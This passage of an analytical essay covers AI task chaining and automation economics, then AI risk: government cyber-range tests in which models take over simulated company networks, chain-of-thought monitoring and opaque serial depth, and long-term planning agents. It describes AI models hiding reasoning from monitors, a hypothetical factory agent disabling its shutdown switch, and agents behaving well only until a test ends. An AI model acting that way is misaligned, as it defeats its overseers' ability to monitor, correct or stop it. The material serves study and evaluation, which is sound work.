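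Even if agents record their lessons in good notes, some agent still has to connect them. If 1,000 subtasks each produce 2,000 words of notes, the project has two million words. Agents could divide up the notes and search for recurring faults. Such a search might have found many of the patterns that Scalyr's engineers looked for. It is harder to notice that a minor detail should become the basis of a new strategy, because the agent that writes the note doesn't know that the detail will matter.

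Agents also often fail to act on information they already have. This happened in most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and more documentation would not have fixed those failures.

A reader who does language-model research replied to Newman that AI research may be easier to automate than large software products. In this reader's experience, an average research project takes three to four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. Exceptions such as GPT-4 are easy to divide into parts. The reader expected that by 2028 AI could automate projects that take two or three researchers three to six months.

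Such projects take roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours of labor. From a 16-hour horizon, the trend reaches them between about September 2028 and February 2029, close to the reader's date. They are also much closer than Scalyr to the tasks METR has measured, so the estimate requires less extrapolation.

Newman's essay contains some evidence on the other side, in a quote from the researcher Nathan Lambert. He recalls that when ChatGPT came out, the later stages of training a model had two or three well-separated steps, which one or two people could manage. Now teams coordinate many lines of work that merge into a few models a year, and Lambert spends his time predicting what will block them. Combining the results has become a larger job, even if each experiment is short.

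Recent measurements show that AI is speeding up this research, but they don't show how well the work divides. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By Amdahl's law, research could also go twice as fast if AI made half of the work almost instant and didn't speed up the other half, so integration could still be a large share of the work.

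### One weak task

Economists have long estimated how technology affects a job by listing its tasks and counting those a machine could do. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) object that this method treats the tasks as separate, when a failure in one can ruin the value of the rest. Their model builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

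In the model, a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If four tasks each have a quality of 2, the output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If one drops to 1, the output falls by half, although average quality falls by only an eighth. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the model describes tasks that all have to go well, whether or not they have to be done in sequence.

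*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* works through what happens when a firm automates some of the tasks. The worker has a fixed number of hours, h, divides them equally among the tasks that remain, and achieves a quality of a for each hour spent on a task. If machines do k of the n tasks with quality θ, then:

output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose the job has four tasks and takes eight hours a day, and a is one. With two hours per task, the worker starts with a quality of 2 on each. A machine does any task it takes over equally well:

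| Tasks automated | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | – | 16 |

The first machine more than doubles output, even though it does its task no better than the worker did, because the worker can now spend more time on the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. It can raise the worker's pay, since improving any of the remaining human tasks multiplies the value of all the others.

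The size of the gain depends on quality rising in proportion to time. If the extra time after the first automation improved each remaining task by only 10%, output would rise to 21 instead of 38. A mediocre machine, with a quality of 1, would then cut output to less than 11.

The last row of the table shows why the worker's position can change suddenly. Removing the worker from the final task would cut output from 64 to 16, so the firm has a strong reason to keep the worker. But if a machine can do that task as well as someone who spends all eight hours on it, the firm loses nothing by replacing the worker. A reader of *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* also concluded that such workers become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

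Higher productivity can also reduce employment before that point. If each worker produces twice as much but customers buy only 50% more, the firm needs a quarter fewer workers. If sales more than double, it needs more workers.

If Newman is right, integration would be among the last tasks left to people on a software project. Under the model, this work would become more valuable as agents took over the coding, and progress on coding alone would not remove the need for someone to do it.

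### Checks and handovers

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the order of the steps. In their model, a worker who gives a single step to an AI has to check the result. If the AI does several consecutive steps, the worker checks only the last result, and the AI repeats the whole run until it passes. If a check takes time t and the AI's chances of success on the steps are q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected cost is:

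cost = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

In one of their examples, with times in minutes, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person | Time to check the AI | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three, it needs about four attempts on average, but each takes only four minutes to check, so the total is 15.6 minutes. Although the AI usually fails at step 2, and a person would take less time on that step alone, the AI takes it over because leaving it to a person would break the chain of AI steps.

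This result assumes that the final check catches errors from every step and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the AI fails a step every time, as GPT-5 did on many tasks near its horizon, repeating the chain only adds cost. Longer chains are more likely to contain such a step.

Whether steps are worth automating can also depend on their order. In another example, two of the four steps suit AI fairly well and the other two don't. When the two kinds alternate, people do all four steps, which takes 28 minutes. When the suitable steps are adjacent, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A list of tasks without their order would not show this difference.

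The model also covers handovers between workers. A firm pays each worker for all the skills in the job, even while the worker is using only one of them, so narrow jobs save wages. But each handover adds time, because one worker has to explain the work to the next. Demirer and colleagues note that this takes less time at natural break points, such as a finished design, than partway through a piece of work.

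They give an example with three tasks, in which the cost of a job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including any handover. The last column shows what would happen if better notes halved the handover times:

| Division of the three tasks | Free handovers | Original handovers | Handovers halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 9 | 18.5 | 13.75 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together | 16 | 18 | 17 |
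| Tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 | 19.5 |
| One worker | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Keeping the first two tasks together is cheapest at the original handover costs, but separating all three is cheapest when those costs are halved. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI could make handovers cheaper by summarizing work and drafting documentation, which supports the reply to Newman. However, the model assumes that the steps are known in advance. Better notes could make a known division cheaper, but the model cannot represent a lesson that changes what the steps should be.

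### Have automated tasks become automated jobs?

Demirer and colleagues also compared what AI could do with what people used it for. They used O*NET, a US database that divides occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters judged that language models could at least halve the time needed for 44% of these tasks, but AI carried out only 13% of them in data on conversations with Claude from 2025.

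Tasks done by AI came in runs that averaged 1.45 consecutive tasks, longer than chance would produce but still very short. A task was about four to six percentage points more likely to be done by AI if AI also did the one next to it, after controlling for differences between kinds of work. These patterns fit the model but don't prove that chaining caused them. Chains have probably become longer since, because conversations from 2025 capture little of what current agents do.

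The effect of scattering is less certain. In business process records, where practitioners had written down the order of the steps, AI did a smaller share of the work when the steps suitable for AI were further apart. In the O*NET data, where GPT-5-mini inferred the order, scattering had no clear effect.

None of these figures measures employment. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure to AI, adoption by a firm, reassignment of a task and change in employment as separate stages, and the process can stop at any of them. It also cites research showing that firms investing in AI can expand their workforce.

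Radiology is the most familiar case of automated tasks without automated jobs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* counts more than 870 radiology AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, but finds that they are assisting radiologists, not replacing them. According to an article that Newman cites, radiologists spend less time reading images than on other activities, such as talking to patients and colleagues. The need for people to combine these tasks could explain why the tools haven't replaced radiologists, but so could regulation or a growing demand for scans.

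*How to AI?* describes a company that automated customer service, announced a large gain in productivity and later had to backtrack. The paper says this happened because empathy, the handling of difficult cases and the company's reputation were more closely connected than a list of tasks suggested. That is close to Newman's argument, though this is only one company, and it may simply have automated too early.

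Jobs can also change in ways that employment figures miss. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with unusual cases and clients, so fewer people qualify for the job, and wages may rise while employment falls. If AI took over the most expert part instead, more people would qualify, and wages could fall while employment rises.

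Cash machines show how long such effects can take to appear. *How to AI?* recounts that they reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for about 25 years. Mobile banking later helped reduce the need for branches.

Jobs with only a few main tasks have less protection of this kind. A management consultant combines at least seven or eight tasks, including research, data analysis and persuading clients. A long-distance truck driver mostly drives, and companies already run driverless trucks commercially on some routes. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* therefore argues that the driver's job is at greater risk, even though the consultant's job scores far higher on standard measures of exposure to AI.

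## Depth and risk: a simulated break-in, hidden reasoning and long-term planners

A single failed step can stop a crime, just as a single failed task can ruin the value of a whole job. A burglar who gets past the fence, the door and the alarm but can't open the safe leaves without the money. If an AI agent must complete a long chain of steps to do serious harm, evaluators need to know how long a chain it can manage. But some harms don't require a chain, such as a fraud in which someone emails the same fake invoice to a million companies. The fraudster profits if a few of them pay, and no email depends on any other. An agent could also be dangerous because much of its reasoning is hidden from the people supervising it, or because it plans further ahead than they expect.

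### A network takeover in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The stages of its earlier ranges run in sequence, starting after the attacker has gained some access. Completing one stage opens the next, as in the debugging job with hidden faults.

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them all. An agent's score is the share of the steps it completes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, and nearly 18 in the seven it didn't finish.

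A newer version of the same model finished the chain in six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Suppose every step were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure. These success rates per step would then produce the two results:

0.963^32 ≈ 0.30 and 0.984^32 ≈ 0.60

Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the chance of taking over the network. With only ten runs per version, some of the difference could also be luck.

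Failure early in a chain can hide what an agent is able to do at later stages. The April version of Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed this range in three of ten runs. When a run fails, evaluators could learn more by starting fresh agents at each later stage.

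### How many tokens the agent may use

The institute lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the five models tested on it were still making progress at that limit. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one. With a much smaller limit, evaluators could mistake a model that had run out of tokens for one that could not follow the chain.

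Within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for shorter, self-contained tasks, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. The longest of those takes 12 hours. The Last Ones takes a person less than twice as long, but the newer version failed four runs in ten with 40 times the token limit. These results show that success on separate long tasks is a poor guide to success on a connected attack. They don't prove that the chain caused the failures, because the two tests differ in more than depth.

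Results also depend on whether evaluators use a token budget for one long run or several short ones. If each of the 32 steps took three million tokens, one run of 100 million could finish the chain, while ten runs of ten million would all stop after the third step. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues found that several shorter runs helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the agent's actions change a lasting environment. They used the network data only to plot progress against tokens, so this finding applies to the ranges indirectly.

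Short runs are more useful if each can continue from where the last one stopped. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. The compromised system served as externalized state. Limiting the length of each agent's session therefore doesn't limit the length of an attack, unless defenders repair the damage between sessions.

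### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research section. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It has no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

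The agents received the objective and nothing else. Constantin gives the number of successes, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

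Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on.

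A setup error also made the attack chain shorter than the institute had intended. The models could reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The depth of that chain is hard to estimate because, without a planted route, there is no list of steps to count. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the span at GPT-6.2 Astra's speed is at most that long. The median run took 15.4 hours and probably included many detours.

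The jump from no successes to success in every completed run may also exaggerate the improvement in each step, because small gains per step multiply over a long chain. But greater reliability probably does not explain the whole jump, because the Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

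Tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also suggest that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both single steps and chains. The average success rate on connected attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On a set of real software and hardware targets, it rose from 14% to 63% for the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, but this result isn't comparable with the 59% because solving a challenge once is much easier than solving it reliably.

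Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the connected scenarios, notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. It concludes that testing only individual tasks underestimates the risk, but this observation suggests the opposite. If a model can do each step but can't join them, single-step tests overstate what it could do in a real attack. They would understate the risk only if people or other software could join the steps for it.

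### Long chains, alert defenders and cheap copies

A long chain of steps gives defenders many chances to stop an attack. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could end it, the agent would get through unnoticed only about 19% of the time. None of these tests measured that risk, because they had no active defenders. AISI did not penalize agents on The Last Ones for actions that would have set off alerts. RAND recommends testing agents against active defenders.

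The million fake invoices don't have this weakness, because blocking one leaves the others in place. If one in 100,000 recipients pays, the fraudster collects ten payments. An agent needs very little depth for this kind of harm. The amount of harm depends mainly on the cost of each attempt, how often attempts succeed, and whether defenders can recognize the pattern and block all the messages at once.

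A hundred copies of the model could attempt a hundred break-ins as hard as Zero Energy at the same time, which would cost $16,800 at $168 each. The harm could be a hundred times as great, even though no chain would be longer. The number of possible attackers can also grow. RAND found that the agent Claude Code can now write and run scripts that once required technical skill, although some people may still find it daunting to install.

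### Reasoning that supervisors can't read

GPT-6 Astra has also raised a concern about monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have a person or another model read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for such monitoring than that of OpenAI's earlier models.

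Monitoring works best when a model can't do the important reasoning without writing it down. One pass through a transformer allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to go through the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a model can do between one readable point and the next.

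To calculate it, they break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, such as an addition. They mark the points where information takes a readable form and find the longest path that doesn't cross any of these points. In principle, they want the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size because otherwise an enormous table listing the answer to every possible input would count as shallow.

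Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, so the depths are:

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Apply activation function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably impossible in practice. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the model's own design provides such a circuit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The length of the text hardly affects the bound; doubling it adds only eight for the smallest model.

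### How design changes the hidden depth

Sheffield and colleagues, at the research organization Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms round up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Other designs built from the same layers could have far more:

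| Design | Approximate hidden depth |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens of readable reasoning | 5,160 |
| Runs through its layers twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Reasons for 1,000 steps in hidden numbers instead of words | 5.2 million |
| Stores unreadable memories and builds on them in later sessions | no fixed limit |

The model in the top row also does millions of operations in sequence over the 1,000 tokens, but about every 5,160 operations it has to pass its results through text that a supervisor can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems to have high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, so that they can solve hard problems in a way people can follow.

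Recurrent networks carry hidden information from each token to the next, which can also increase serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that Kimi-K3, an open model that uses Gated DeltaNet, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, which they consider somewhat concerning. The feature that lets such networks track shuffled cups in one pass may also let them do more reasoning without writing it down.

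A team's hidden depth depends more on the form of its messages than on the number of agents. If a thousand agents coordinate through readable notes, as they did in the second Fermat run, the team has no more hidden depth than a single pass of one of its models. If they exchange hidden numbers, the depth grows with the longest chain of these messages. Similarly, when an agent condenses its history, an unreadable summary adds hidden depth but a text summary does not.

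### What counts as readable?

Estimates of serial depth depend heavily on which points researchers mark as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that writes many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 steps. If the drafts are readable, the bound on its serial depth is 23,571, 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, its depth is roughly 48 times as great, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

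Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, such as prose or code, and if developers do not later add new kinds of output or train the model to use the tokens to encode something else. By this rule, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. But text that turns into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a model can have a low depth and a chain of thought nobody can follow.

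It is unclear whether greater depth explains why Astra is harder to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that Astra may run some of its layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Training may also have changed how Astra writes, which a measure of depth would not detect.

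### What hidden depth can and can't tell a supervisor

A low upper bound on serial depth limits how much sequential reasoning a model can do in secret, but a high one shows only that the design allows such reasoning. The models that Allen-Zhu trained on ordinary text had many layers and still could not make two hops in one pass, so a model may use only a small part of its depth.

Even a low bound helps only if the harmful reasoning is long. A model doesn't need thousands of words of thought to send a fake invoice or falsely claim that it has run a test. It could also spread its reasoning over many tokens without stating it openly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle learn to hide a message undetectably in ordinary-looking text. They also cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to succeed had difficulty evading a monitor. Those results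 are encouraging, but they don't show what further training could produce.

Tools leave another gap because Sheffield and colleagues don't count the computer an agent uses as part of the AI system. An agent can write ten readable lines of code that carry out a billion steps in sequence. A supervisor can read the code but may not be able to predict its results or effects.

Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. The most useful implication for supervisors who worry about scheming is therefore that, when they read the chain of thought, they are more likely to see a long plan than a quick, harmful decision.

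### Agents that look far ahead

Some researchers think that planning far ahead is itself the danger. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

A simple example shows how such an incentive can arise. Suppose an agent runs a factory that makes one unit a day, and values only output. Its operators will switch it off after day 30. Disabling the switch would take the agent five days, during which the factory would make nothing.

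| How far ahead the agent looks | Output if it leaves the switch alone | Output if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 | 15 |
| 60 days | 30 | 55 |

An agent that looks 20 days ahead leaves the switch alone, and one that looks 60 days ahead disables it. The break-even point is 35 days. Both agents have the same goal and are able to disable the switch, so they differ only in how far ahead they plan. The example assumes that they care about nothing but that goal. Developers try to train agents that also value honesty and human control, and the dispute is largely about whether anyone can confirm that the training has worked.

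Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing can show a long-term planning agent is safe. Suppose the operators watch the factory agent for ten days before they rely on it. An agent that looks 60 days ahead can recognize that it will produce more in the long run if it behaves well until the test is over. Good behavior during a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the agent is a better planner. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues propose barring developers from building long-term planning agents above some level of capability and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting.

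Such a rule needs a way to identify the agents it covers. Testing an agent's ability to plan is easier than testing whether it would deceive people, but an agent with a reason to hide its intentions may also have a reason to hide its ability. Regulators would probably have to rely on something harder to hide, such as the computing power used in training.

*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could check these in an agent's logs without guessing at its plans. But the length of a sequence is different from how far ahead the agent plans. An agent can summarize a thousand documents without looking ahead, and a single carefully chosen email can be part of a plan that takes years. Limiting autonomous actions would still give people regular chances to intervene, which could be useful whatever the agent was planning.

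### Large goals from bounded services

Five years before the *Science* paper, the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI needs long-term planners at all. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an alternative, a large collection of AI services rather than a single agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time.

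To plan a railway, for example, one service might forecast passenger numbers, another might draw possible routes and a third might estimate the costs. Each would deliver its result and stop, and people would choose what to do next. No service would gain anything by avoiding being switched off, because its task would already be over. Drexler believes that most complex problems can be split up like this, according to Lee's (2021) summary in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*. He sees agents as one kind of product that can provide services, but doesn't think progress in AI requires them, as EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* explains.

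MAKER and the Fermat teams support part of this argument, because in both cases work that would have been too much for one model became manageable in pieces. But they also illustrate the main objection, that limiting how far each part looks ahead does not limit how far the whole system can carry a plan. No call in the MAKER run looked more than one move ahead, yet together the calls moved the whole tower, because the fixed strategy given to every call supplied the foresight. An inspector who examined such calls one at a time would find no long-term planner, even if together they were carrying out a plan to ruin a company.

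The definition of a service also allows this. A service that writes a ten-year plan in one hour uses bounded time and resources and delivers a bounded result. Other services could then carry out the plan one piece at a time. Drexler's approach still has an advantage here, because people can read the plan and reject it before anyone acts on it. That advantage disappears if another agent approves the plan and assigns the pieces. In the second Fermat run, a lead agent assigned the work without any human direction. Its goal was harmless, but the same arrangement could be used for a harmful one.

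It is also unclear whether bounded services can compete. If Newman is right that workers on a large project have to learn from one part how to do the next, a system of separate services will do worse than an agent that remembers the whole project, and companies will have a commercial reason to build agents with longer memories and plans. They would lose much less by keeping each agent's task bounded if Cotra is right that most large projects are bundles of shorter ones.

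### What evaluators can measure

Each of these risks calls for a different test, and the tests become possible at different times:

| Measurement | When it is possible | A likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| How long a chain the agent can complete | After training | Too few tokens, or no defenders |
| How much sequential reasoning can stay hidden | Before training, from the design | Text that counts as readable but isn't |
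| How far ahead the agent plans | After training | The agent hides its plans, or several agents share one |

Evaluators have the most practice with chains. To judge the risk from a network attack, they could report the success rate at several token budgets, with and without active defenders, and the cost of each success. The cost would also indicate how many attacks someone could afford to run at once. For fraud and other shallow crimes, the cost and success rate of a single attempt matter more than performance on any chain.

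Planning depth is harder to measure. The study of language models playing a board game reconstructed their plans from their written reasoning, which works only if the writing reflects the planning. If a model can do a great deal of hidden reasoning, a short written plan would be weak evidence that the model lacks a longer one. Keeping opaque serial depth low would therefore make tests of planning more trustworthy, though it would not make the model plan less.

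Evaluators could also infer lookahead from an agent's choices. They could offer an investment that uses up resources now and returns more after 5, 20 or 80 steps, and record the longest delay at which the agent still accepts it. That delay would be a minimum estimate of the agent's lookahead, because it may look further ahead when more is at stake. To cover Drexler's systems of services, evaluators would have to run the same test on the whole team, including the software that divides the work and any notes that the agents pass on.
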